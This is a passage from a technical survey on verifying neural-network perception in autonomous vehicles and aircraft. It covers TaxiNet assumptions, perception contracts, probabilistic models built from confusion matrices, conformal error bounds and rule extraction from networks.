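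### Local specifications for TaxiNet

The weakest assumption describes sequences of estimates, but developers often test a network on single labelled images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also extract rules that apply to one image at a time. They use the machine from the third step, which still contains the error state. For each state of this machine where some estimates lead directly to an error, they look up the aircraft's true state and write a rule that forbids those estimates in that true state. A network that obeys all these rules satisfies the assumption.

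One rule covers an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and points between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right. The network must report either that the aircraft is on the right and pointing straight or right, or that it is in the centre and pointing right. Each of these estimates makes the controller turn left, which is the only command that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. The rule therefore allows the network to report the position as centre if the heading is correct, but forbids "on the right, pointing left", even though that position is correct.

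The same reasoning gives the permitted estimates for each of the seven true states that the aircraft can reach in the smallest model.

| True position | True heading | Safe commands | Permitted estimates (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Straight | Any | 9 |
| Centre | Left | Straight, turn right | 6 |
| Centre | Right | Straight, turn left | 6 |
| Left | Straight | Straight, turn right | 6 |
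| Right | Straight | Straight, turn left | 6 |
| Left | Left | Turn right | 3 |
| Right | Right | Turn left | 3 |

When the aircraft is centred on the taxiway and pointing straight along it, no single wrong estimate can cause a failure. An ordinary accuracy score gives that mistake the same weight as one made at the taxiway's edge.

TaxiNet's test results show that many of its mistakes don't break the rules. Păsăreanu and colleagues list how often the network confuses one range with another. If position and heading errors are independent, as in their model, then TaxiNet gets both ranges correct only 31% of the time when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, but it obeys the rule 74% of the time. More than half of its mistakes in this case therefore still satisfy the rule.

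Boeing has used the local specifications to help write requirements for the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest using the specifications in training, so that any permitted estimate counts as correct. They think the extra freedom might produce a better network, but they left the experiment for later.

### Model size and the monitor experiment

The time needed to compute the assumption grows with the number of position ranges. The network's size doesn't affect it, because the network isn't in the model. With three ranges, M₁ has 99 states, and the algorithm produces a 7-state assumption in less than a tenth of a second. With 101 ranges, there are 303 possible estimates, M₁ has 92,709 states, and the algorithm takes 81.5 seconds on a MacBook Air to produce a 301-state assumption. With 51 ranges it takes 2.9 seconds, so roughly doubling the number of ranges makes the calculation 28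 times slower. A system with more state variables would need a coarser grouping.

These sizes are for a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates. Engineers need this version for a run-time monitor because the aircraft has no direct access to its true state. It is generally stricter than the full assumption, and for some systems no assumption about estimates alone can guarantee safety. It works for the taxiing model because the starting state is known and each command has only one result, so the past estimates determine where the aircraft is. The assumption has one state for each true state the aircraft can reach, seven in the smallest model and 301 in the largest. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind could move the aircraft without changing the monitor's state, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

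Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the monitor with PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a model. They represented TaxiNet by its error frequencies on the 11,108 Boeing images, and stopped the run whenever an estimate violated the assumption. They confirmed that the monitored aircraft never exceeded its limits. But the probability that the monitor would stop the aircraft approached 1 as the run got longer. This happened with two versions of the network, though much more slowly with the more accurate one.

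The result is unsurprising for any network that sometimes violates the assumption. If the chance of a violation at each step were a constant q, the chance of at least one in n steps would be 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which approaches 1 however small q is. The experiment also shows that TaxiNet doesn't satisfy the assumption. The monitored aircraft is safe because it stops, so a usable system would need either a network that rarely triggers the monitor or a better response than stopping.

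### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra, P. Madhusudan and their colleagues at the University of Illinois developed a related approach for systems with continuous states. Their perception contract is a map M from each true state x to a set M(x) of permitted estimates. They use the network's observed errors to choose M, whereas Păsăreanu and colleagues derive their assumption without using the actual network.

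Miao and colleagues state two conditions that a perception contract has to meet for a set R of safe states and a set E of environments. Let ŷ(x, e) be the network's estimate in state x and environment e. As before, h is the controller and f the dynamics.

- Conformance: ŷ(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in R and every e in E.
- Correctness: f(x, h(y)) ∈ R for every x in R and every y in M(x).

Conformance is a condition on the network, while correctness is a condition on the rest of the system. If both hold, R is an invariant. When the system is in R, the estimate lies in M(x) by conformance, so the next state is in R by correctness, and the same argument applies at every later step. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy but correctness harder.

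A car in a lane illustrates correctness. Let d be its distance to the right of the centre in metres. At each step the controller moves it left by half the estimated distance ŷ, so d′ = d − ŷ/2. If the car has to stay within 2 metres of the centre, the permitted estimates are those with

2d − 4 ≤ ŷ ≤ 2d + 4.

At the centre, ŷ can be anywhere from −4 to 4, so the estimate may be wrong by up to 4 metres either way. At the right-hand limit, where d = 2, ŷ can be anywhere from 0 to 8, so the estimate may be up to 6 metres too high but only 2 metres too low. A single error bound for the whole lane would have to be 2 metres, which would forbid many harmless errors.

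The choice of invariant also affects whether a network can meet the contract. Suppose the engineer requires the car never to move further from the centre, or |d′| ≤ |d|. For positive d, the permitted estimates are then 0 ≤ ŷ ≤ 4d. At d = 0 the only permitted estimate is exactly 0, so no real network could meet the contract.

This happened in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, a 2022 forerunner of perception contracts by Hsieh, Li and colleagues. They studied a simulated electric car that uses the network LaneNet to find its lane. They divided the car's positions and headings into cells and used regression to find the network's typical estimate in each. An optimiser then found how far an estimate could deviate from the typical one without breaking the invariant. With 160 cells, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates in several cells fell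 within the permitted distance. Near the centre of the lane, almost none did, although the car was safest there. The invariant required the tracking error never to increase, so it allowed no perception error when the tracking error was already zero. An invariant that only kept the tracking error below a fixed limit removed the problem at the centre. The share of estimates within the permitted distance remained low in the corners of the grid of cells, where the car really was unsafe.

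### Learning a contract from counterexamples

The largest correct M would correspond to the weakest assumption, but it may be too complicated to write down. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, instead look for a simpler correct contract that contains every harmless estimate the network gave on a set of images. They doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, because nobody can predict the errors a network will make in each region.

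The method alternates between a learner and a checker. Each training example is a pair of a true state and an estimate, and it is positive if the controller's response to the estimate preserves the invariant. The learner builds a decision tree that uses sums and differences of the variables to separate the positive pairs from the negative ones without error. The checker, an optimisation program called Gurobi, searches for a pair that the tree permits but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, that pair becomes a new negative example and the learner builds another tree. The process ends when the checker finds no counterexample.

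One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and points about 6 to 9 degrees towards it. Let a be the position error in metres and b the heading error in radians, with positive errors steering the car away from the line. If a + b is below 0.163, the contract requires b to be below 0.132 (7.6 degrees). If a + b is 0.163 or more, a + b must be below 0.415 and the estimated heading must meet one further condition. The contract allows large negative errors while a + b is below 0.163, because they steer the car harder towards the line.

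Astorga and colleagues tested the method on the simulated car, with 24,144 pairs in 40 regions of position and heading. With the strict invariant, which requires that the car's distance from the ideal state never grow, they found contracts in 31 regions. Relaxing the invariant to let the distance grow as long as it stayed below a threshold raised the number to between 33 and 40, depending on the variables in the contract and on whether the speed could vary. They also tested the method on a small farm robot that drives between rows of corn and hits the plants if it strays more than 38 centimetres. With the relaxed invariant and the richer set of variables, they found contracts in all 25 regions.

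The contracts also generalised to new images. In 800 simulated drives, Astorga and colleagues compared the contracts with a direct check of whether each estimate preserved the relaxed invariant. The two agreed on more than 99.8% of estimates in regions where every training image had been harmless, and on 80% to 89% in the other regions. For the farm robot, the figures were 100% and 83% to 99%, respectively.

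A network can violate its contract and still have high agreement, because agreement also counts dangerous estimates that the contract forbids. In 10 of the car's 40 regions, some training images led to estimates that broke the relaxed invariant. For example, when the car is at the edge of the lane and faces outwards, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives off the road. Any correct contract for such a region has to exclude those estimates, so LaneNet is sure to violate it.

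The correctness half has a smaller gap. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and uses floating-point numbers, so it sometimes returned false counterexamples that the contract already excluded. When it returned only false ones, the researchers accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that this is not a proof. An exact solver or a proof certificate could settle those cases.

### Refining the operating domain

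A contract may fail because the network performs badly in some weather or lighting. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents DaRePC, an algorithm that reduces the set of environments until it finds a contract that works. It produces both the contract and an operating domain.

DaRePC first samples true states and environments and runs the perception system on each. One regression gives the centre of M(x), and a second sets its radius so that a chosen share of the estimates falls inside. The algorithm then replaces perception with M and computes the system's reachable sets. If they stay within the requirement, the algorithm has found a correct contract. If a reachable set lies completely outside the requirement, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If a set is partly outside, it divides the starting states, removes environments in which the estimates are far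 from the true states, and learns a new contract from what remains.

Conformance here is a percentage. If a share p̂ of n random samples falls inside the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For δ = 0.001 and a gap of 1 percentage point, this requires about 34,500 samples. Li and colleagues used 40,000.

They tested DaRePC on a simulated aircraft that finds the runway with a camera and descends from a height of about 120 metres. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The two environmental variables were the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 refinements, the algorithm found a correct contract that contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates.

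DaRePC found an operating domain with an irregular shape that an engineer would be unlikely to guess. It excludes some conditions with nearly normal ambient light, because glare from the sun hides the runway's features, but includes some darker conditions where the sun makes up for the weak ambient light. The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 simulated landings inside the domain and failed in 8 of 10 outside it. For a wider range of starting positions, DaRePC found a counterexample instead, and all 30 simulated landings from that region failed.

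The second test used a racing drone with 12 state variables, flying through gates in a simulation of the researchers' laboratory. DaRePC needed 23 refinements and reached a conformance of only 72.4%. The drone met the requirement in all 20 simulated flights inside the domain and violated it in 19 of the 20 flights outside it.

These simulations support the operating domains better than they support the proof. The proof requires every estimate to lie inside the contract, but only 29,590 of about 30,000 did during the 30 safe landings, an average of about 14 violations per landing. One landing also left the computed reachable sets. The proof therefore can't explain why all 30 were safe. They were probably safe because the aircraft moves little between estimates and can recover from an occasional bad one, but the contract can't express that tolerance.

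### Lyapunov perception contracts

An invariant keeps a system inside a safe set, but it doesn't ensure that an aircraft returns to its intended path after a disturbance. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adapts perception contracts to this kind of requirement. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from where it should be. If V keeps falling at a sufficient rate everywhere outside a target set, the system converges to that set. The conformance condition is unchanged, but the correctness condition now requires V to fall in this way for every estimate that M permits.

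The lane example shows what this demands of perception. Suppose the car moves continuously, with its distance d from the centre changing at a rate of −kŷ for some positive k, and let ŷ = d + v, where v is the perception error. With V = d²/2, the rate of change of V is

d × (−kŷ) = −kd(d + v).

If the error never exceeds b, this is negative whenever the car is more than b from the centre. The car therefore converges to within b of the centre, but is not guaranteed to get any closer. In the taxiing model discussed earlier, a constant 3-metre error likewise held the aircraft 3 metres off the line.

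For the landing aircraft, the target set allows an error of 3.6 metres from the planned path. The algorithm divides the aircraft's states into a grid and uses CROWN, the linear relaxation method, to bound the rate of change of V in each cell. CROWN analyses the aircraft and controller with M in place of the vision system, so the size of the perception network doesn't matter. If the bounds don't guarantee that V falls everywhere outside the target, the algorithm removes some environments and learns a new contract.

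Li and colleagues ran the method on simulator images with varying light and sun angle, and on Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. In both cases they found a contract and a range of conditions in which the aircraft converges to its path, provided that perception conforms to the contract. The Google Earth images are closer to what a real camera would see, but the light and snow were still numerical settings. The method needs a short list of such settings and can't remove a condition that isn't on the list.

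### Conformance of the real network

The papers by Mitra's team prove that the system is safe if the network conforms to the contract, but they only test whether it does. Quanta Magazine makes a broader claim, crediting the team with proving the safety of lane tracking and automated landing. In January 2024, it also reported that the method was helping to land drones on aircraft carriers and that Boeing planned to test it on an experimental aircraft.

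The researchers acknowledge this. Păsăreanu and colleagues say it is infeasible to formally check the assumption on the camera and network. Astorga and colleagues write that nobody can prove conformance, because there is no formal description of which images correspond to which true states. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading their test percentages as the probability that the system is safe, since the test images may not match the conditions in use. In 2026, Miao and colleagues still describe conformance as something to validate with data. They also used contracts in reverse at run time to infer possible true states from an estimate. This failed to prevent 12 of 45 unsafe driving scenarios, possibly because of poor conformance.

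A weakest assumption or a correct contract is therefore a requirement on the component, and it describes the component only once someone has shown that the component conforms to it. Perception contracts are easily mistaken for descriptions because their shape comes from the network's own errors, which makes them resemble measurements. Verifiers that work from the weights could prove conformance, but only over a definable set of images, such as the output of an image generator.

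For the proof of the conventional half, Astorga and colleagues' theorem also requires the model of the vehicle and its surroundings to include every behaviour of the real ones. Engineers have long experience of meeting this condition, for instance by allowing for a range of speeds or some skidding. It is much easier to meet than conformance, but a model as coarse as the three-by-three taxiing grid doesn't meet it.

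Even an unproved requirement improves testing. An ordinary test drive shows only that the car stayed safe at the speed and on the surface of that drive. Astorga and colleagues describe a car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, where LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. At low speed the car still satisfies its invariant, so the drive looks successful, but the estimate violates the contract because the same mistake would be dangerous at a higher speed. Checking estimates against the contract requires the car's true position, so Astorga and colleagues suggest collecting the data in places with extra position sensors.

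## Measuring the error from data

An engineer can measure a perception network's errors even when nobody can prove that the network conforms to a contract. As with a pressure sensor that came without a data sheet, the engineer puts the network in known situations, records its errors and calculates a bound. This requires only the network's inputs and outputs, so the supplier can keep the weights secret and the network can be any size. If the test images come from the real camera, the measurements also include the effects of glare and dirt that an image generator might miss. The analysis of the rest of the system can use the resulting probability or error bound directly.

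### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues start from a table that developers routinely produce. A confusion matrix counts how often each true state led to each estimate. For TaxiNet's heading on the 11,108 Boeing images, the counts are:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
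| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives probabilities. An aircraft that points straight ahead gets the estimate "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. In general, if C(s, y) is the number of images with true state s and estimate y, then

α(s, y) = C(s, y) / Σ C(s, y′),

where the sum runs over all estimates y′. This table α, called a probabilistic abstraction, replaces both the camera and the network. It has to be probabilistic because the same position can produce many different images, depending on light and weather.

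The next step combines α with the controller h and the dynamics f. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum of α(s, y) over all estimates y for which f(s, h(y)) = s′. For example, when the aircraft is centred and straight, TaxiNet estimates its position as centre with probability 0.842, right with 0.148 and left with 0.010. The model treats position and heading errors as independent, so these probabilities are multiplied by those for heading. Adding up the probabilities of the estimates that lead to each command gives a 61% chance of going straight, 27% of turning right and 12% of turning left. Right turns are common because TaxiNet often estimates that a straight aircraft is pointing left, and the controller responds by turning right.

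Repeating this for every state produces a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A model checker such as PRISM can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, the calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

The chain draws a new error at every step, regardless of the previous one, but real errors often persist. If an aircraft stayed centred and straight, ten false "left" readings in a row would have a probability of about 7 in a million under the chain, while steady glare could cause all ten. Păsăreanu (2023), in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calls the method "average-case" analysis and argues that a system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a fair defence of the method as a first test,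 since a system that fails on average doesn't need a subtler analysis.

### One model per scenario

The average can mislead if it mixes different conditions. A confusion matrix that pools all of Boeing's images, for example, does not accurately describe TaxiNet's behaviour in either bright or dark conditions. When Watson and colleagues split the images by lighting, TaxiNet's mistakes in the dark differed in both kind and number. With the aircraft centred and straight, TaxiNet got both position and heading right in 964 bright images and reported a left heading in 44. In dark images, it got both right in 499 and reported a left heading in 621.

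Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate Markov chain for each condition. They define a scenario as a condition plus a number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark, and summarise it by a matrix A and a vector b. The entry A(s, s′) is the probability that a run starting in state s ends in state s′ without failing, and b(s) is the probability that it fails on the way. Two scenarios in succession have the summary

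A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

The formula for b adds the probability that the system fails in the first scenario to the probability that it survives the first and fails in the second. Suppose a system has two safe states, with failure probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 per scenario. If it starts a scenario in the first state, it ends in the first state with probability 0.6 and in the second with probability 0.2. Its failure probability over two identical scenarios, starting from the first state, is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

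Computing the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds. After that, analysing any sequence of scenarios takes only matrix multiplication. The table gives the highest failure probability for two 20-step scenarios in a row, given at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts centred and straight.

| First scenario | Second scenario | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
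| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by nearly half.

The second case study was a simulated F1Tenth car, a small racing car that navigates by laser distance measurements. The scenarios are kinds of track segment. With a similar starting condition, the car failed with probability at most 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns, and never failed over four straights. The bound was 51.4% for a right turn, two straights and a left turn, although that route has only one left turn. This bound hardly changed with the car's starting position, so the earlier segments probably leave the car badly placed for the left turn. Adding up a separate failure rate for each segment would miss this effect, but the matrix A accounts for it by carrying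 the car's state from one segment to the next.

Engineers often don't know the order of conditions in advance. For this case Watson and colleagues look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states. Every scenario that starts from φ must fail with probability at most ε, and the surviving runs must satisfy φ again at the end. Any k scenarios, in any order, then fail with probability at most

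1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The condition φ works like an invariant on probabilities instead of states. The proof for TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark conditions uses ε = 0.306, which allows a failure probability of 84% after five scenarios. In bright light alone, ε = 0.01 is enough. For the racing car, ε is 0.74 if the track can contain all three kinds of segment, 0.13 without left turns and zero on straights.

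Bounds as high as 0.74 are useless as safety guarantees. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because their vehicle models are coarse and the rule is not tight. The comparisons are more useful, because a designer can see from them that dark images and left turns need work first.

### Errors in the measured probabilities

TaxiNet never reported a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so that entry in its confusion matrix is zero and the Markov chain treats the mistake as impossible. But a mistake with a true probability of 0.14% would still have about a 5% chance of never appearing in 2,101 independent images. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability but left out transitions they had not observed. The calculation also scaled badly, and they could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

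*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both sampling error and the error from averaging over a range of states. Each row of a confusion matrix covers such a range, and the network's accuracy can vary within it. For example, an obstacle detector might work better at the near end of a 5-metre range of distances than at the far end, so its average accuracy over the range would be wrong for both ends.

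Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the states into bins.
2. Replace each bin's measured probability with a confidence interval. If the whole model has to be right with 95% confidence and there are 40 bins, each interval needs 99.875% confidence, because the chances of error in separate bins can add up to at most 40 × 0.125% = 5%.
3. Widen each interval by the amount the probability changes within the bin, which they estimate with logistic regression.

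A model checker then finds the lowest and highest safety probabilities that these intervals allow. Larger bins contain more data, so their confidence intervals are narrower, but those intervals need more widening.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. The car used the YOLO11 network as its detector, and the data were 181,000 recorded detections. The car crashed in 330 of 500 test runs. At every bin width they tried, their method's range of safety probabilities contained the 95% confidence interval for the true value. The range from the plain count-based model never contained the true value. This is good evidence that raw counts can give a wrong answer even with a lot of data. Their method assumes that the regression captures at least as much variation within each bin as actually occurs. They report that this assumption largely held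 in their case studies, but they leave its theory for later work.

### Conformal prediction

Reachability tools and perception contracts need a bound on the error v rather than a failure probability. Conformal prediction provides this bound without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the common "split" version of conformal prediction. The developer trains the network on one part of the data and holds back n cases for calibration. The error on calibration case i is Rᵢ = |true value − estimate|. The aim is to bound the error Rₙ₊₁ on a new case, whose true value is unknown.

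The one assumption is exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the n + 1 cases are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. The new error is then equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. (Ties can only help.) It is no larger than the kth smallest calibration error exactly when its own rank is k or lower, and this has probability k/(n + 1). For coverage of at least 1 − α, the engineer needs k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α, and the smallest whole number that satisfies this is

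k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The bound is the kth smallest calibration error. With 99 calibration errors and 95% coverage, k = (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, so the engineer takes the 95th smallest error. If that error is 2.4 metres, the specification is that the next estimate will be within 2.4 metres of the truth with probability at least 95%. The derivation does not depend on the network, so the bound is also valid for a poor network, though it will be larger.

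For 95% coverage, the method needs at least 19 calibration cases. With fewer, k is larger than n and the bound is infinite.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, but an engineer has only one calibration set, and its errors may be unusually small. For independent errors with a continuous distribution, 99 calibration cases have about a 2.5% chance of producing a bound whose true coverage is below 90%. Taking the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th gives true coverage of at least 95% with 96% confidence. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses this stronger guarantee, called training-conditional coverage. It suits a specification better because an engineer will calibrate once and then rely on the result for years.

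The bound also doesn't limit how far an error can exceed it. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes a similar point about reachable sets. A conformal set contains a new run with the chosen probability, but it may not be close to the full reachable set. If that probability is 95%, the set doesn't limit where the other 5% of runs can go.

### Bounds for a whole run

A vehicle's errors must stay within bounds for a whole run, but successive errors in a run are not exchangeable, because the image at step 51 is far more similar to the one at step 50 than to one from another day. An engineer therefore can't count 100 images from one run as 100 calibration cases.

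Whole runs can be exchangeable if each starts independently under the same conditions. The simplest method calibrates an error bound for each time step separately across runs, then adds the steps' failure probabilities to limit the failure probability of the whole run. If a run has 100 steps and may break its bounds with probability at most 5%, each step is allowed 0.05%. With n calibration runs, a finite bound at that level requires (n + 1) × 0.0005 ≥ 1, so n must be at least 1,999. With exactly 1,999 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error that any run had at that step, so a single bad run can determine it.

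The sum is also wasteful if bad runs tend to be bad for many steps, because the method then counts the same run many times. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers this method alongside a more efficient one.

The more efficient methods give each run a single score. This score can be the largest error in the run, in which case 19 runs are enough for 95% coverage. But this gives one bound for all steps, so a large error late in the run loosens the bound at the start. A time-based method from 2024 multiplies the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum, and an optimiser chooses the weights that make the bounds tightest overall.

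### Bounds that depend on the state

Perception error often depends more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. A camera image blurs at high speed, and laser measurements are less reliable near some corners. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into M regions and calibrates a separate error bound for each. A run's score in a region is its largest error there. If each region's bound fails with probability at most α/M, all of them hold for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

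The allowance is now split over regions instead of time steps. Bounding each step of a 90-step run separately would require 1,799 calibration runs for 95% coverage. With seven regions, 139 runs through each are enough.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) lets the allowance differ between regions as long as the total stays at α. Giving more of it to a region with large errors tightens the bound there and slightly loosens the bounds elsewhere. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates, chooses the region boundaries and the allowances. It gives more weight to regions that the system visits often and to early time steps, because early errors have longer to grow. Geng and colleagues choose the regions on one set of runs and calculate the bounds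 on another. Using the same runs for both would break exchangeability, because the regions would be fitted to those errors.

They then pass the bounds to Verisig, the reachability tool, which treats them as worst-case limits. If every error in a run stays within its bound, the run stays inside the reachable sets, so the probability that a run leaves them is at most 5%. This argument works even if errors within a run depend on each other, which the Markov chain doesn't allow. It gives a usable version of the assume-guarantee rule, in which the perception component meets its guarantee for a whole run with probability 95%, and so does the system.

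When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the reachability tool has to follow a separate branch for each region, and the branches multiply. Geng and colleagues group branches whose centres are close together and replace each group with one set that contains all of its members. This remains sound but makes the sets larger. With a limit of 25 branches per step, the analysis took 49 hours and proved that a simulated racing car stays at least 9 centimetres from the walls. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and proved a minimum distance of 21 centimetres. Raising the limit to 500 took 336 hours and didn't improve that distance, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches have multiplied.

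They compared their method with the time-based one on two simulated systems. In Mountain Car, a standard problem, a weak car has to roll back and forth to climb a hill. In this version, a network estimates the car's position from blurred images. In the second system, a racing car takes a corner using laser measurements. The table shows the runs with the smallest reachable sets for each method, all with a target of 95% coverage.

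| | State-dependent | Time-based |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Mountain Car: coverage on test runs | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Racing car: total area of reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: proven distance from walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: verification time | 213 hours | 196 hours |
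| Racing car: coverage on test runs | 97.5% | 94.6% |

On Mountain Car, using seven regions made the reachable sets 21% smaller but took five times as long. The result depends heavily on the number of regions. With only two, the total width was at least 9.496, much worse than with the time-based method. On the racing car, the sets shrank by only 0.5%, which hardly supports the paper's claim that they were "significantly smaller" in both cases. The gain of about a centimetre in proven distance is more useful, and the higher coverage suggests that the regional bounds could still be tightened. Coverage slightly below 95% is to be expected from chance variation in the calibration and test runs.

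All these bounds assume that the calibration runs used the same controller as the final system. A new controller might keep the car in a difficult region longer, which would raise the largest error there. A confusion matrix is easier to reuse because it records the estimates for each true state separately. If the images in each state stay representative, an engineer can combine the same matrix with a different controller.

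### Average coverage and coverage in each condition

Conformal coverage is marginal, meaning it is averaged over cases. Suppose 90% of a network's images are bright and 10% are dark. If the bound holds for every bright image and half of the dark ones, coverage is 95%, which meets a 95% specification. But the bound would fail half the time for a pilot taxiing at night. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor predicting how far a drug will lower patients' blood pressure. The predictions could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

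A specification would ideally give conditional coverage, meaning that the bound holds with probability 95% for each possible input. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that if inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees this for every distribution must produce intervals with infinite expected length at almost every input. An exact input almost never occurs twice, so however much data an engineer collects, the errors at one input could be far larger than those at its neighbours, and no finite interval is guaranteed to cover them.

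Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be possible, with 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to achieve this is to demand 99.5% marginal coverage. At most 0.5% of all cases then fall outside the bound, and even if they all belong to one group of 10%, they are only 5% of that group. But 99.5% intervals can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if it has to work for every possible group and distribution.

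An engineer who names the groups in advance, such as bright and dark images, can calibrate each one separately and get 95% coverage in each. Every group needs at least 19 cases of its own for a finite bound, so 200 combinations of light, weather and position would need at least 3,800. When groups overlap, a method from Barber and colleagues calculates a bound for each group and uses the largest one that applies to the new case. Geng and colleagues similarly calculate bounds for regions of the state space, but within each region these bounds still average over everything else, such as the weather.

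Another approach keeps individual inputs but relaxes the guarantee. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) treats the miss rate as a function of the input, smooths that function, and limits a norm of the result. Inputs with high miss rates then count for more than they would in an ordinary average, which discourages concentrated failures but provides no separate guarantee for any particular condition.

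The choice of groups matters more for images than for most data. Barber and colleagues proved that no method relying on exchangeability alone can beat the crude one at guaranteeing coverage over every group of images with similar pixel values when the number of input dimensions is at least 2n + 1, where n is the number of data points. A TaxiNet image has 216,000 colour values, while Boeing's 11,108 images would put the limit at 22,217, so the dataset is about ten times too small, even if pixel values varied continuously. Groups defined by a few physical quantities, such as distance from the centre line and brightness, don't have this problem. But someone has to choose those quantities, and the bound holds only while the cases in each group resemble the calibration data.

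## Reading rules and programs out of the network

Bounds measured from data treat the network as a black box and hold only for conditions like those of the calibration runs. Interpretability researchers instead examine the network's internals and try to restate what it computes as a set of rules, an automaton or a short program. If they succeed, engineers can apply the tools they already use for conventional software.

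Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the most ambitious case for extracting programs from networks. They want powerful AI systems to run only code that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, and they expect this code generally not to be a neural network. Networks are good at learning because training can improve the weights in small steps, which is much easier than searching through all possible programs. This advantage ends with training, after which running the network is only one of many ways to do a large calculation in parallel. Engineers could therefore let a network discover an algorithm, extract it as ordinary code and deploy the verified code, with no expected loss of performance. A language model could write the code directly, or a second AI system could extract it from the network's weights.

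This argument explains why the extracted code could run efficiently, but it doesn't show that the code would be easy to verify. Transcribing a network's arithmetic into Python produces code as opaque as the network. Whether extraction makes verification easier depends on whether the network's knowledge has a compact form, and for recognising pedestrians it may not have one. Tegmark and Omohundro also leave people to write the specification, with help from AI, and writing one for pedestrians was the original difficulty.

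### Rules for part of the input space

A less ambitious approach is to find rules that cover only some inputs. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) start with a guarantee, such as that the network chooses a certain class, and search for an assumption that implies it. They build the assumption from patterns of which neurons are on or off, where a ReLU neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero.

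Their example network has inputs x₁ and x₂ and two layers of two neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b).

The score for class 1 is c − d and the score for class 2 is d − c. Suppose a is on and b is off. Then b = 0, so c = 0.5a, which is positive, and d = 0, so class 1 has the higher score. In terms of the inputs, the contract is that if x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the network outputs class 1. The assumption is stricter than necessary, because the input (1, 0) also gives class 1 even though b is on.

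For a larger network, the algorithm starts from one input that gives the desired output and records which neurons are on. It then drops conditions as long as a solver can still prove the guarantee. The resulting region of inputs has flat faces and is often tiny. To cover more inputs, Gopinath and colleagues run the network on many inputs, record the on-off pattern in a single inner layer, and train a decision tree to predict the output from the pattern. Each path through the tree that is right for all the training inputs becomes a candidate rule, which the solver then tries to prove.

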